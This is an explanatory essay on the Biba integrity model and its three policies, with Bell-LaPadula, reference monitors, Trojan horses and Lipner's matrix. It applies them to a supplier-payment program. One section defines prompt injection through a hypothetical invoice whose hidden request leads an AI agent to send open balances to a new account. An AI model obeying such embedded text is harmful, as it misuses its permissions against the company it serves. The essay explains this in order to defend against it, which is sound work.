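# The Biba integrity model, Lipner's integrity matrix and the labelling of untrusted text

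## What integrity and access control mean, and where language models come in

The Biba integrity model is a set of rules for computer systems that keeps untrustworthy data from corrupting trusted programs. Kenneth Biba described it in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the United States Air Force by MITRE, a non-profit research corporation. In 1982 Steven Lipner combined Biba's rules with older rules for secrecy and applied both to commercial data processing. His integrity matrix is the resulting table of labels for staff, programs and data.

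Suppose a company uses a program to pay its suppliers. To do its work, the program has to read invoices and letters, some of them from people the company has never dealt with. Any of these may contain a false account number. If a language model does the reading, a message may also contain an instruction to the model to pay somebody else. The company needs the program to read the message without letting the sender decide where the money goes. Biba and Lipner would label both the program and the message and apply fixed rules to those labels, which works only if somebody can label the message correctly.

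### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, uses a payroll system to distinguish the three aims of computer security. Secrecy means that an employee cannot find out the boss's salary, integrity means that the employee cannot change their own salary, and availability means that the paychecks come out on time. Integrity became harder to protect when records moved from paper to computers. Landwehr (1981) notes in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* that a change to an electronic record is harder to detect, and that there is often only one copy to alter.

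Access control serves the first two aims by deciding which programs may read or change which data. A *subject* is an active element of the system, in practice a running program. An *object* is a passive container of information, such as a file or a message. Biba started from the secrecy model in *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), which treats subjects as surrogates for users and allows one user to have many. For example, someone with a top-secret clearance may log in at the secret level. The programs started in that session then cannot read top-secret files, even though the user is cleared to read them.

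Biba's MITRE report defines three kinds of access. A subject *observes* an object when it reads information and its own later state depends on what it read. It *modifies* an object when it changes the contents so that a later observer ends up in a different state. It *invokes* another subject when it requests a service from that subject. Biba counts invocation as a special case of modification because the request changes what the other subject does next. He treats running a program file as observation because a subject gets its instructions by reading the object that holds them.

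In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel that included Lipner how to make that safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer. The panel assumed a hostile user who already had a legitimate account and could write and run any program. Guards and locked doors don't stop such a user, so the defence has to sit in the part of the machine that controls what programs can reach. The panel built its plan around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a subject to reach an object against a list of permitted accesses. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells.

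Anderson sets three requirements. The monitor must be protected from tampering, no access may bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Biba's corresponding requirements are that the monitor be protected, complete and provably correct in its behaviour. The commercial systems of the day did not meet them. On the Honeywell 635, for instance, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. GCOS III could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Teams had also succeeded in breaking into it.

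The remedy was to move the checks into a small core, the *security kernel*, and to prove the necessary properties of that core alone. By 1977 the Air Force programme had built a kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer and was designing another for Multics, a large time-sharing system. Biba worked out his integrity rules for the Multics kernel. Landwehr reports, however, that designers had trouble isolating all the security functions of a general-purpose system without making the kernel fairly large and slow.

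Even a perfect monitor depends on many assumptions. Anderson's list of them includes the positive identification of every user, physical protection of the machine and hardware that works. The entries in the matrix must also be correct, because if somebody has marked a file wrongly, the monitor will enforce the wrong mark.

### Mandatory control and the Trojan horse

Control over what a subject may do can be *mandatory* or *discretionary*, a distinction Landwehr traces to the American military's handling of classified documents. The law forbids anyone to pass classified information to a person without the right clearance, and this restriction is mandatory. The holder of a document must also judge whether a cleared colleague needs to see it, and this part is discretionary. In a computer, control is discretionary when the owner of a file decides who may use it, as with ordinary file permissions.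 It is mandatory when the system enforces a rule that users cannot change (Lipner calls this "non-discretionary"). A system can apply both, in which case an access must pass both checks.

Under discretionary control, even a careful owner cannot stop a file from leaking through a program that an authorised reader runs. In Sandhu's illustration, Tom owns a confidential file, which he lets Dick read and wants to keep from Harry. Dick is loyal to Tom, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and Harry has put extra code in it. When Dick opens Tom's file, the editor does what Dick asks, but it also copies the text into a new file and gives Harry permission to read it. The rules allow every step because the editor runs as Dick's subject, with his permissions, and Dick may read Tom's file and share any file he has created.

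Such a program, apparently useful but with a hidden function that serves somebody else, is called a *Trojan horse*. The second volume of Anderson's study credits the attack to Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency, and it also describes a text editor as the ideal program to give an unsuspecting computer centre. Sandhu considers it hardly practical to check all software for hidden code. The remaining option is to limit what any program can do, whether or not it contains hidden code.

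Bell and LaPadula's model does this with secrecy levels. Biba restates it in the MITRE report as three axioms. Write *sl(x)* for the secrecy level of *x*, and read ≤ as "at or below":

- a subject *s* may observe an object *o* only if *sl(o) ≤ sl(s)*;
- a subject *s* may modify an object *o* only if *sl(s) ≤ sl(o)*;
- a subject *s₁* may invoke a subject *s₂* only if *sl(s₁) ≤ sl(s₂)*.

The first two are usually shortened to "no read up" and "no write down". The need for the second is less obvious, but ADEPT-50, a system without it, shows why it matters. The System Development Corporation built ADEPT-50 in the late 1960s, and it ran at several sites in the Pentagon. As Landwehr describes it, ADEPT-50 let a job open a file only if the job's level was at least as high as the file's, and it gave each new file the highest level of anything the job had opened since log-in. But it did not stop a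 job from writing secret material into an existing unclassified file, so a Trojan horse running on behalf of a cleared user could copy secrets to where uncleared users could read them.

With both rules in force, Harry's editor cannot pass Tom's file to Harry. Suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearances and Harry has none. If Dick runs the editor at the Secret level, it can read Tom's file, but it can write only to files at Secret or above, which Harry's programs cannot open. If Dick runs it at the Unclassified level, it cannot open Tom's file. The rule against writing down applies only to programs, so Dick may still write an unclassified letter himself. The design assumes that people will not leak secrets but that their software might.

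The protection is not complete. If Harry had also held a Secret clearance, the rules would not have hindered him, since they govern only movement between levels. A Trojan horse can also send signals without writing to any file. For example, it can take up and release a large amount of memory, and a program at a lower level can detect this by asking for memory and seeing whether it gets any. Such paths are called *covert channels*. Sandhu says they can carry up to several million bits per second where nobody has tried to close them. Multicians, a website on the history of Multics, describes one in that system that was about as fast as electronic mail for short messages.

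The larger problem in daily work is that the rules forbid much harmless activity. For example, someone who removes the secrets from a report and releases the rest at a lower level is writing down, which breaks the second rule. Bell and LaPadula allow for this with *trusted subjects*, programs exempt from that rule because their builders can rely on them not to leak. Landwehr objects that the model gives little guidance on which programs should be exempt.

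### Ranks, categories and the lattice

Secret and Unclassified lie on a single line, one above the other. Military labels are richer: each has a rank and a set of categories, which stand for subject areas that only some cleared people need to know about. Landwehr gives the rule for comparing them. For ranks *a* and *b* and sets of categories *c* and *d*,

(*a*, *c*) ≥ (*b*, *d*) if and only if *a* ≥ *b* and *c* ⊇ *d*.

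One label *dominates* another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For example, two ranks, Confidential and Secret, and one category, Nuclear, make four labels. Secret–Nuclear dominates all four, and all four dominate plain Confidential. Neither plain Secret nor Confidential–Nuclear dominates the other, because plain Secret has the higher rank but lacks the category. A subject at one of these two labels can neither observe nor modify an object at the other.

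| A subject labelled | may observe objects labelled | may modify objects labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Confidential | all four labels |
| Confidential–Nuclear | Confidential; Confidential–Nuclear | Confidential–Nuclear; Secret–Nuclear |
| Secret | Confidential; Secret | Secret; Secret–Nuclear |
| Secret–Nuclear | all four labels | Secret–Nuclear |

A *partial order* is an ordering that may leave some pairs uncompared. It has to satisfy three conditions: every label dominates itself; if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C; and two different labels never dominate each other. A partial order is a *lattice* if every pair of labels also has a least upper bound (the lowest label that dominates both) and a greatest lower bound (the highest label that both dominate). For plain Secret and Confidential–Nuclear, the least upper bound is Secret–Nuclear and the greatest lower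 bound is plain Confidential.

The upper bound determines the label for a document that combines sources. A report that draws on a Secret file and a Confidential–Nuclear file must be labelled Secret–Nuclear, and repeating the operation gives a label for any number of sources. Each new category doubles the number of possible labels. Sandhu cites a lattice based on military practice whose four ranks and eight categories allow 1,024 labels, of which only 21 were in use.

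Under the first row of the table, a program at the lowest label may modify objects at every label. This does not harm secrecy, because information moves only upward, but it lets an unclassified program damage or destroy secret data. Some systems prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level. Biba instead gave integrity its own set of levels and applied the secrecy rules to them in reverse.

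### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A *language model* is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or part of a word, is in a given text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this to produce an answer of any length. Developers first fit the model to a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The *context* is all the text the model receives when producing an answer. It commonly includes instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the surrounding software has fetched, all joined into one sequence.

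By itself, a language model only produces text. It can act through a *tool call*, in which it writes the name of a function and its inputs, such as a payment function with an amount and an account number, in an agreed format. Ordinary software recognises the format, carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools in this way. In Biba's terms, an agent is a subject. It observes the messages and files that enter its context, and it modifies objects and invokes other programs through its tool calls.

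*Prompt injection* is text in an untrusted input that a language model follows as an instruction. An *untrusted input* is data from a source with no authority to direct the system that reads it. Suppose the company from the opening example tells an agent to read the day's invoices and pay those that match an order. Below the total, one invoice has a request, addressed to whatever software is reading it, to send all open balances to a new account. If the agent makes that payment, it uses the permissions it already had to read invoices and to pay, and nobody has broken into the computer or altered the agent's code. Harry's editor used Dick's permissions in much the same way, but Dick could have declined to use the editor, whereas the company set up the agent to read its invoices.

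## Biba's report of 1977: the threat and the levels

### A secure Multics for the Air Force

Honeywell's *Prototype Secure Multics Specification* (1976) describes two ways the military coped without a computer that people with different clearances could safely share. A site could treat everything on its computer as if it had the highest classification present, which meant clearing every user and terminal for that level. Or it could give each level its own computer, or its own hours on a shared one. Both methods were expensive, and neither let people at different levels work at the same time.

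Van Vleck (2025), in *B2 Security Evaluation*, traces the attempted remedy to Roger Schell, an Air Force major who started Project Guardian in 1975 to rebuild Multics around a small security kernel. The most privileged part of Multics then had about 44,000 lines of code, and so much of it was unrelated to security that nobody could hope to verify the security-related code. Honeywell, which built and sold Multics, shared the work with MIT and MITRE. Biba wrote for MITRE under a contract with the Electronic Systems Division, which ran the project for the Air Force.

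The project was mainly about secrecy. Honeywell named sabotage by a Trojan horse as a danger but left it out of the design, reasoning that it would seldom happen in general-purpose computing. Honeywell conceded that such sabotage could do far more harm at a command-and-control site. Biba's report deals with this danger.

The text in circulation is dated April 1977 and marked "Revision 1". *Computer Security Bibliography* (Discepolo, 1980), MITRE's own list of the literature, gives the same date, and *Biba Model* (Millen, 2011) gives 1977. Many citations give June 1975 instead. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), an early example, attaches that date to ESD-TR-76-372, the number printed on the 1977 revision. The revised text cannot be that old, because its reference list includes an article from May 1976. There was presumably an earlier issue, and the 1975 date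 probably belongs to it.

The project had lost its support by the time the revision appeared. In 1976 the Office of the Secretary of Defense told the Electronic Systems Division to stop its research on computer security, and according to Van Vleck the work on a smaller kernel never became part of the Multics product. Biba's chapter on Multics therefore describes a design but reports no experience with it. He writes that people would have to use his recommended policy to judge its usefulness.

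### Integrity as keeping to a code

Biba begins with two dictionary senses of integrity, an unimpaired condition and firm adherence to a code of values. A person with integrity acts consistently by some standard, whether or not the standard is good. Biba applies this idea to a *subsystem*, a set of subjects and objects grouped by function or privilege. In the MITRE report, a subsystem has integrity if it "can be trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior".

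The code is whatever the subsystem's creator intended. Suppose the company that pays its suppliers by computer has designed its program to pay the oldest invoice first. The rule may be foolish, since it forgoes discounts for early payment, but the program has integrity as long as it follows the rule. If a supplier manipulates the program into paying a newer invoice first, the program has lost its integrity, even if the company saves money.

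Biba also assumes that somebody outside the system has checked at the start that the subsystem performs properly, so the remaining task is to keep it that way. He uses *sabotage* to mean any modification of a subsystem that the initial check did not take into account.

Ivan (1991), in *A Comparison of Data Integrity Models*, points out that this definition concerns the parts of a computer system and how they behave, whereas David Clark and David Wilson, in their later model, define integrity as a property of data. Ivan also notes that if someone altered data before they arrived from elsewhere, protecting them afterwards only preserves the error. The company may guard its file of invoices perfectly and still keep a false account number in it.

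### Four kinds of threat

In the MITRE report, Biba sorts threats by where they come from and how they work. An *external* threat comes from another subsystem, and an *internal* one from the subsystem itself. A *direct* threat is an improper change made straight to the target, such as a write into a protected database. An *indirect* threat works through data or programs that the target uses. Biba gives two examples of each combination, the first about harm to a person's body and the second about a computer.

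| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | An attack with a knife; one subsystem overwrites the program code of another | Poison hidden in food; one subsystem gets another to use a malicious subroutine, which is a Trojan horse attack |
| **Internal** | Deliberate self-harm; a program that rewrites its own code | Poor care of one's own health; a program that rewrites its own code by accident because a stored memory address is wrong |

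Bad input is an external, indirect threat, which puts it in the upper right cell. Biba expressly lists supplying false data as an external threat, and it is indirect because the victim damages itself by using the data. In the company's case, a stranger sends an invoice with a false account number. The mail program stores the invoice, and the payment program reads it and writes the false number into the list of payments. The money goes to the wrong account even though the stranger never touches that list and every program does only what its permissions allow.

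A monitor also needs more information to stop an indirect threat than a direct one. For a direct threat, it only has to compare the subject with the object in a single access. For an indirect threat, Biba writes, the system must be able to identify at every access the information's original source and the path it took. In the example, the system must still be able to identify where the account number came from after the mail program has copied it.

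Biba's remedy for the poisoner is to identify the people who might commit assault, keep them away from possible victims, and make sure nobody hires them as cooks or waiters, so that nobody has to test the food. This works if one can tell beforehand who is dangerous and do without their services. The company can do neither with its post, because it has to read invoices from suppliers it has never dealt with.

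Biba applies the same classification to the Multics kernel. A direct external attack would write into the kernel's data or enter its code at an unintended point. An indirect attack could pass the kernel a value that it fails to check, or tamper with an ordinary library routine on which the kernel relies, such as one that computes square roots. Biba's answer to such tampering is to give the kernel its own copy of any such routine, which outside programs cannot change. The internal threats he lists are hardware that does not behave as the designers assumed, and storage mapped so badly that a working area overlaps the kernel's own code.

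### Why one secrecy level is not enough

Defence Department rules already required controls to protect the integrity of data, but according to the MITRE report, people had interpreted them as rules about disclosure. Biba uses a database of interstate transport routes to show why that interpretation was inadequate. Many minor programs use the routes, so nearly everybody should be able to read them. But military logistics programs would depend on them in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change them.

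The secrecy rules, which ban reading up and writing down, cannot let every program read the routes while limiting which programs can modify them. If every program is to read the routes, they must be at the level of the least-cleared program, say Unclassified, but then every unclassified program may also modify them. Moving the routes up to Top Secret is worse, because only top-secret programs could then read them, while every program could overwrite them. A stricter version of the rules, under which programs write only at their own level, still lets unclassified programs change unclassified routes.

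One way round this is to reserve a secrecy level below that of every ordinary program. Every program could then read the routes, and no ordinary program could change them. But the program that updates the routes would have to run at that level, where it could not read any classified material. The lowest secrecy level would also become the most privileged one for changing data, and the system would have to keep ordinary users from starting a session there.

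Biba's solution is a second label, for integrity. The routes can be Unclassified for secrecy, because their disclosure does no harm, and Top Secret for integrity, because their corruption would do great harm. He makes the same point about programs with the example of a library routine that finds the best route for a shipment. Anyone may run it, but it needs at least as much protection against change as the most critical program that calls it.

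### Levels for data

An *integrity level* in the MITRE report has two parts, like a military secrecy label. The first is a rank, which Biba calls an integrity class. In his examples, he borrows the names of the secrecy ranks. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised modification could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. He leaves open whether a real system should use the same names for both kinds of label.

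The second part is a set of *compartments*, which correspond to the categories of secrecy labels and divide the system by area of work. Biba suggests logistics, simulation, real-time command and control, and budget control. These four allow sixteen sets, and with three classes there are 48 possible levels. Levels compare in the same way as secrecy labels, so a Top Secret program for budget control does not dominate a Confidential file in the logistics compartment, and it should not change that file however much its owners trust it with budgets.

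Biba does not think that a computer can decide how important information is, so people outside the system do. Under a mandatory policy, their decision holds for as long as the object exists, which can cause trouble when people put the data to new uses. For example, a table compiled for a training exercise would start with a low level. If a logistics program later came to depend on it, corruption of the table would do more damage, but its label would stay the same.

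A greater difficulty is that an object's level has to serve two purposes. Biba assigns it by the damage that corruption would cause. But in strict integrity, the policy he recommends, a high level also marks the object as safe for a trusted program to use. For the transport routes, one level can serve both purposes, provided that the data were sound at the start and only trustworthy people have changed them since. For an invoice from a stranger, the two purposes conflict. A false account number could cost the company a large sum, which is a reason to set the level high, but nobody has vouched for the sender, which is a reason to set it low. If the company considers only the potential damage, its program will rely on data that should not be trusted.

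Biba's design for Multics avoids this by labelling some data according to how they arrive. Each connection between a process (a running program) and an outside device has an integrity level, and a message between processes can have a level no higher than its sender's. Nobody has to examine the contents to label them, but everything that arrives over one connection is treated the same, whoever wrote it.

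### Levels for people and their programs

The MITRE report bases people's integrity levels on the security clearances that the government had already granted them. A person's clearance sets the range of levels at which that person, and any program running for them, is trusted not to make malicious changes. Within this range, each program gets the lowest level at which it can do its job. For example, a program that tidies up simulation results might run at the Confidential level, with access only to the simulation compartment, even if the officer running it is trusted up to Top Secret. If the program turns out to be malicious, it can do little damage elsewhere.

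Biba justifies using clearances in a footnote and a few sentences. He writes that someone trusted not to reveal information is unlikely to modify it maliciously, and that a person's trustworthiness can't be neatly divided into one part for disclosure and another for sabotage. He cites no evidence for this. It is plausible as a claim about treason, because an officer who would sell secrets to an enemy might well damage a database for the same enemy, and one who would refuse to sell secrets would probably refuse to damage the database too.

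One case in Biba's own report fits the assumption badly. User A owns a database and wants to let user B read it, but does not trust B to leave it intact. Biba gives A a discretionary control for this purpose, a list of permitted users that A can change at any time. Even if A and B have a private quarrel and clearances concern loyalty to the country, A trusts B to see the data but not to alter them, which is the division that Biba calls impractical.

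Whoever maintains the transport routes needs a very high integrity level but may never need to see a secret. Under Biba's rule, the Air Force would have to clear that person for top-secret material before they could correct a road table. A clearance also reveals little about how someone will handle the temptations of ordinary office work. A payroll clerk who sees everybody's salary might never gossip about it but still be tempted to raise their own. Honesty with money is different from discretion about information, and most businesses have no clearances from which to derive either.

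The inference is weaker still for programs, because a user's clearance is no evidence about the person who wrote the software. Harry's text editor did what Harry intended even though it ran with loyal Dick's permissions. Biba's recommended policy addresses this danger by giving the editor's file an integrity level too, and by forbidding a subject to run program files below its own level. This protects Dick only if somebody has judged Harry's work correctly and labelled the file to match.

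### How fine the enforcement must be

The MITRE report requires the granularity of enforcement, meaning the size of the units the mechanism can tell apart, to match the granularity of the policy. A mechanism that can only open or close a whole file cannot enforce a policy that treats parts of the file differently. The company has this problem with its invoices. It wants the program to use the amount due and disregard any other request on the page, but if the system labels whole files, both have the same label and the program cannot use it to tell them apart.

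In one place, Biba's Multics design assigns integrity levels to units smaller than a file. Processes exchange messages through a shared store called a message segment, and each message has its own integrity level. This is possible because the system handles every message as a separate item. These levels would not distinguish reliable from unreliable statements within a single message.

Biba reasons similarly about when to make checks. A *static* check happens once, for example when somebody examines a program before its first use, while a *dynamic* check happens at every access. Suppose an examiner reads a program and confirms that it modifies only one particular file, which it finds by name. If users can rename files, somebody can later give that name to a different file, and the program will modify the wrong one even though its code hasn't changed. Biba concludes that checks have to be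 dynamic in a shared system where people constantly create, delete and rename things.

### What Biba leaves out

Dynamic checks cannot deal with internal threats. A payment program must be able to write to the list of payments. If an error makes it write the wrong amount, the monitor detects only the same subject modifying the same object as usual, so it has no grounds to refuse. Biba therefore leaves faults inside a program to *program verification*, the attempt to prove from a program's text that it meets its specification. He does so even though he thinks a subsystem that endangers itself is more likely to be incorrect than malicious.

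The mandatory policies also have little effect on honest mistakes, according to the MITRE report, which describes them as protection against malicious modification. In a footnote, Biba compares a privileged program with an accidental error to the monkey that types *Hamlet* if it lives long enough, because the program will sometimes make a change that should have been prevented. Only controls designed for the particular application could catch such a change, and these also depend on verification.

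The line between an internal fault and an external attack depends on what the initial check covered. Biba notes that the proof of the kernel's correctness assumes certain values for the inputs to its functions, and that the kernel must ensure that it gets them. The same holds for the company's program. Suppose its specification requires it to compare every account number with a list of known suppliers. If it skips the comparison and pays a stranger, the fault is internal, and verification should have found it. If the specification assumes that the account numbers on invoices are genuine, the program can pay a stranger and still have passed its check, and only control over what it reads can protect it.

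## Biba's three policies and what each guarantees

The company's payment program can't verify whether an account number is genuine, so it must rely on rules about what it may read and what it may then change. The MITRE report offers three sets of such rules: the *low-water mark policy*, the *ring policy* and the *strict integrity policy*. In the lecture slides *Modeling Integrity*, Young writes that only strict integrity had much lasting influence, and that "the Biba model" usually refers to this policy.

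### The rules for observing, modifying and invoking

In the table, *il(x)* is the integrity level of *x*, and ≤ means "at or below". All three policies allow a subject to modify an object, or invoke another subject, only if the target's level is at or below the subject's own. They differ in what happens when a subject observes an object. The codes in the table are the axiom numbers from Biba's report.

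| Policy | *s* may observe *o* | *s* may modify *o* only if | *s₁* may invoke *s₂* only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | always, but afterwards *il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))* (A3.1) | *il(o) ≤ il(s)* (A3.2) | *il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)* (A3.3) |
| Ring | always | *il(o) ≤ il(s)* (A3.4) | *il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)* (A3.5) |
| Strict integrity | only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)* (A3.6) | *il(o) ≤ il(s)* (A3.7) | *il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)* (A3.8) |

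Strict integrity reverses the two secrecy rules to "no read down" and "no write up". A program may read only data that is at least as trustworthy as itself, and may change only data that is no more trustworthy than itself. The ring policy drops the rule about reading and keeps the rest.

In the low-water mark policy, *il′(s)* is the subject's level just after it observes the object, and *min* is the greatest lower bound of the two levels. The subject may read anything, but its level drops to the lowest level it has read and never rises again. Biba adapted this from the *high-water mark* in secrecy systems such as ADEPT-50, where labels rose to the highest level a job had opened.

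When levels include compartments, a subject can drop below the level of every file it has read. Suppose a Secret program in the budget-control compartment reads a Secret file in the logistics compartment. The greatest lower bound of the two levels is Secret with no compartments, which is below both. The program drops to that level and can no longer modify budget files, although it has read nothing ranked lower than Secret.

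### One invoice under each policy

Suppose the company uses only two levels, High and Low. The payment program and the list of payments are High. A stranger's invoice, which contains a false account number, is Low. To pay the invoice, the program must observe it and then modify the list.

Under strict integrity, the monitor prevents the program from observing the invoice, because the program's level is above the invoice's. The false number can't reach the list, but strangers' invoices go unpaid, even honest ones. The program keeps its level and can still do other work, such as making the payments in a High file of standing orders. Starting the program at Low would not help, because it could then observe the invoice but not modify the list.

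Under the low-water mark policy, the program drops to Low when it reads the invoice, and the monitor then refuses to let it modify the list. The money is as safe as under strict integrity, but the program also loses the ability to make payments unrelated to the invoice. Those payments would have gone through if the program had entered the standing orders before reading the invoice, so the order of work matters under this policy.

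Biba calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable". By reading a lower-integrity object, a subject can lose write access it needs for its own work, and it can recover only by being restarted. Programmers would also find general-purpose software awkward to write, because each read can shrink the set of files a program may change. University of Texas at Austin's *Biba's Other Policies*, another set of lecture slides, calls this unnecessary lowering of integrity levels *label creep*. The University of Illinois' *Integrity Policies* (2009) points out that, in a long-running system, it can leave no subject able to modify High objects.

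Under the ring policy, the program reads the invoice, stays at High and writes the false number into the list, so the money goes to the wrong account. Comparing each account number with a list of known suppliers would have caught the fraud, but the policy does not require this. Biba makes the subject responsible for checking the data it observes, and he wants program verification to confirm that it does so. The ring policy is also the only one of the three that lets the program pay an honest stranger.

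### Information transfer paths

The example has only one program between the invoice and the list, but data may pass through many programs and files, so Biba needs a result that holds for a chain of any length. He defines an *information transfer path* as a sequence of objects *o₁, …, oₙ₊₁* and a sequence of subjects *s₁, …, sₙ* in which each subject *sᵢ* observes *oᵢ* and modifies *oᵢ₊₁*. Information can then move from the first object to the last by successive reads and writes (UC Davis course slides, 2025).

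For instance, let *o₁* be an incoming message, *s₁* the mail program, *o₂* the file where the mail program stores the message, *s₂* the payment program and *o₃* the list of payments. The message can affect the list through the two programs, even though its sender has no access to the file or the list.

Biba's theorem for strict integrity (T3.2) is that if a path leads from *o₁* to *oₙ₊₁*, then *il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁)*. The proof goes as follows:

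1. Take any subject *sᵢ* on the path. It observed *oᵢ*, so by the rule for observing, *il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ)*.
2. It also modified *oᵢ₊₁*, so by the rule for modifying, *il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ)*.
3. The ordering of levels is transitive, so these two inequalities together give *il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ)*.
4. This holds for every subject on the path. Joining the inequalities end to end gives *il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ il(o₁)*.

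So if the message is Low, everything it can affect along such a path is also Low. The list of payments is High, so no such path can lead from the message to the list, and the monitor must have refused at least one of the accesses needed to complete it. The theorem also covers incomparable levels. For example, information from a file in the logistics compartment cannot reach a budget-control file of the same rank, because the budget file's level is not at or below the logistics file's.

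The same conclusion holds for the low-water mark policy (T3.1), but it needs a different proof because a subject's level can change. When *sᵢ* observes *oᵢ*, its level becomes the greatest lower bound of its old level and the object's, which is at or below *il(oᵢ)*. The level can never rise, so it is still at or below *il(oᵢ)* when *sᵢ* modifies *oᵢ₊₁*. A subject can modify only objects at or below its current level, so *il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ)*, as before.

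For this argument, Biba assumes that accesses happen one at a time and that each subject on the path observes before it modifies. Without this assumption, the theorem would be false as stated. A High program could write to the list of payments and then read the Low invoice. Both accesses are legal, and the definition of a path does not mention time, so they would count as a path from a Low object to a High one, although no information moved from the invoice to the list. Strict integrity does not need this assumption because the levels are fixed and the program is not allowed to make both accesses, in either order.

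The ring policy has no such theorem. Its rule for modifying still gives *il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ)*, but it has no rule for observing, so the subject's level need not be related to that of the object it read. The payment program is a counterexample, since the ring policy lets it observe a Low invoice and modify a High list. The policy guarantees only that the subject in the last step, which wrote to the list, was High.

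A University of Illinois slide on the ring policy wrongly states that the "same information flow result holds". Biba writes that the policy gives weaker assurances, particularly against indirect modification. A student who relied on the slide would expect the ring policy to stop the false account number, but it stops only direct writes to the list by a Low program.

### When objects sink, or only a record does

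Biba also considers two variants of the low-water mark policy. In one, a subject may modify any object. When *s* observes *o*, the level of *s* becomes *min(il(s), il(o))*, and when *s* modifies *o*, the level of *o* becomes that same minimum. In the example, the payment program becomes Low when it reads the invoice, and the list becomes Low when the program then writes the false number into it.

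In a sense, information still flows only from high to low, because the list is no longer a High object. But the list still contains the false number. Biba objects that the variant does not prevent improper modifications and only makes them apparent. Careless programs would also lower every subject and object to the lowest level in use. He concludes that the variant seems ill-suited to a computer system.

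Letting an object's level sink also changes what the level means. Purdue University's *Integrity*, lecture slides on Biba's report, distinguishes the quality of the information in an object from the object's importance. When a program writes bad data into a file, the file's quality can fall while its importance stays the same. In Purdue's view, an object's quality should be at least as high as its importance. Lowering the label can show that the quality has fallen below that point, but it can't repair the data.

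The other variant, the *low-water mark integrity audit policy*, leaves the integrity levels alone and refuses nothing. The system keeps a separate *corruption level*, *cl*, for each subject and object:

- when *s* observes *o*, *cl′(s) = min(cl(s), cl(o))*;
- when *s* modifies *o*, *cl′(o) = min(cl(s), cl(o))*.

An object's corruption level is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into it. After the fraudulent payment, the list would have a corruption level of Low, so an auditor would know that something untrustworthy might have affected it. The recorded level may be too low, because a program might read a Low file without using any of it in what it writes next. Biba notes that a detailed trace of the data a program used could make the level more accurate.

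Biba thinks the audit policy might help the administrators of a benign environment, where people share information and no one expects an attack. He calls it useless for preventing corruption, since it reports only what has already happened. The delay matters less in a training exercise, where an auditor who finds a suspect route can still correct it, than in a payment system, where the money may be gone before the auditor finds the suspect payment.

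### Running a program and calling on one

Because Biba treats running a program file as observing it, the rules for observing also determine which programs a subject may run. Suppose that when Dick uses the text editor that Harry wrote, Dick's subject is High and the editor's file is Low. Under strict integrity, Dick's subject can't run the editor. Under the low-water mark policy it can, but its level drops to Low when it reads the first instruction, so the hidden code can't change High files. Under the ring policy, the editor runs at High and may change any High file that Dick has permission to change. Biba would leave the defence to programming conventions or to the user checking that the program is the right one.

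The rule also applies to the library routine that finds routes for shipments. If the routine's file is Top Secret for integrity and has all the compartments, every subject's level is at or below the file's, so every subject may run the routine. Only subjects at the file's level may modify it, so a critical logistics program can rely on the routine without keeping a private copy.

A subject may execute program files at or above its own level, but it may invoke only subjects at or below that level. In Biba's design for Multics, calling a library routine inside a process counts as execution, so the process must be at or below the routine's level. Creating, deleting or waking another process counts as invocation, so the other process must be at or below the caller's level.

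The University of Illinois and Purdue University slides blur this difference by using the word "execute" for invocation. Their rule is that *s₁* can execute *s₂* if and only if the integrity level of *s₂* is at or below that of *s₁*. Someone who took this as the rule for running program files would let trusted programs run untrusted code, which strict integrity is meant to prevent.

The separate rule for invocation is necessary because an information transfer path consists only of observations and modifications of objects. Without the rule, the Low mail program could cause a payment run by invoking the High payment program at the wrong moment, without itself reading or writing any High object. Biba's rule forbids this call because the payment program has a higher integrity level than the mail program.

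The rule makes ordinary cooperation between subjects difficult, however. The MITRE report explains that a call that returns takes two invocations, one to start the other subject and one to hand control back. Each subject therefore needs permission to invoke the other, which the rule allows only if their levels are equal. A High program can invoke a Low one, but the Low program can't invoke the High one to return control, and under strict integrity the High program can't read the result.

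No system could apply this rule to its own kernel, because every program, even the least trusted, must be able to ask the kernel for services. For these calls, Biba instead uses the eight *rings* built into the Multics hardware, in which lower numbers mean more privilege. A program in an outer ring may call a more privileged procedure only at a fixed entry point, and only if its ring is within the range allowed for that entry point. The kernel copies the values it receives into its own storage, where the caller cannot change them, and checks them before use.

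The ring policy is named after this hardware but differs from it. The policy fixes the level of each subject and object for its lifetime and forbids upward calls. A sufficiently privileged subject can change the hardware's ring settings, so Biba counts the hardware mechanism as discretionary control.

### Why Biba recommends strict integrity

Biba recommends strict integrity for user programs. He thinks it gives the greatest practicable protection, because its ban on reading down is a significant barrier to Trojan horses. The low-water mark policy gives similar protection, but he considers subjects whose levels change undesirable in practice. He also favours strict integrity for its simplicity. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had recently shown how difficult it is to formulate effective access rules of arbitrary kinds, and Biba reasons that a simple rule applied everywhere is the easiest to enforce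 in a certifiable way.

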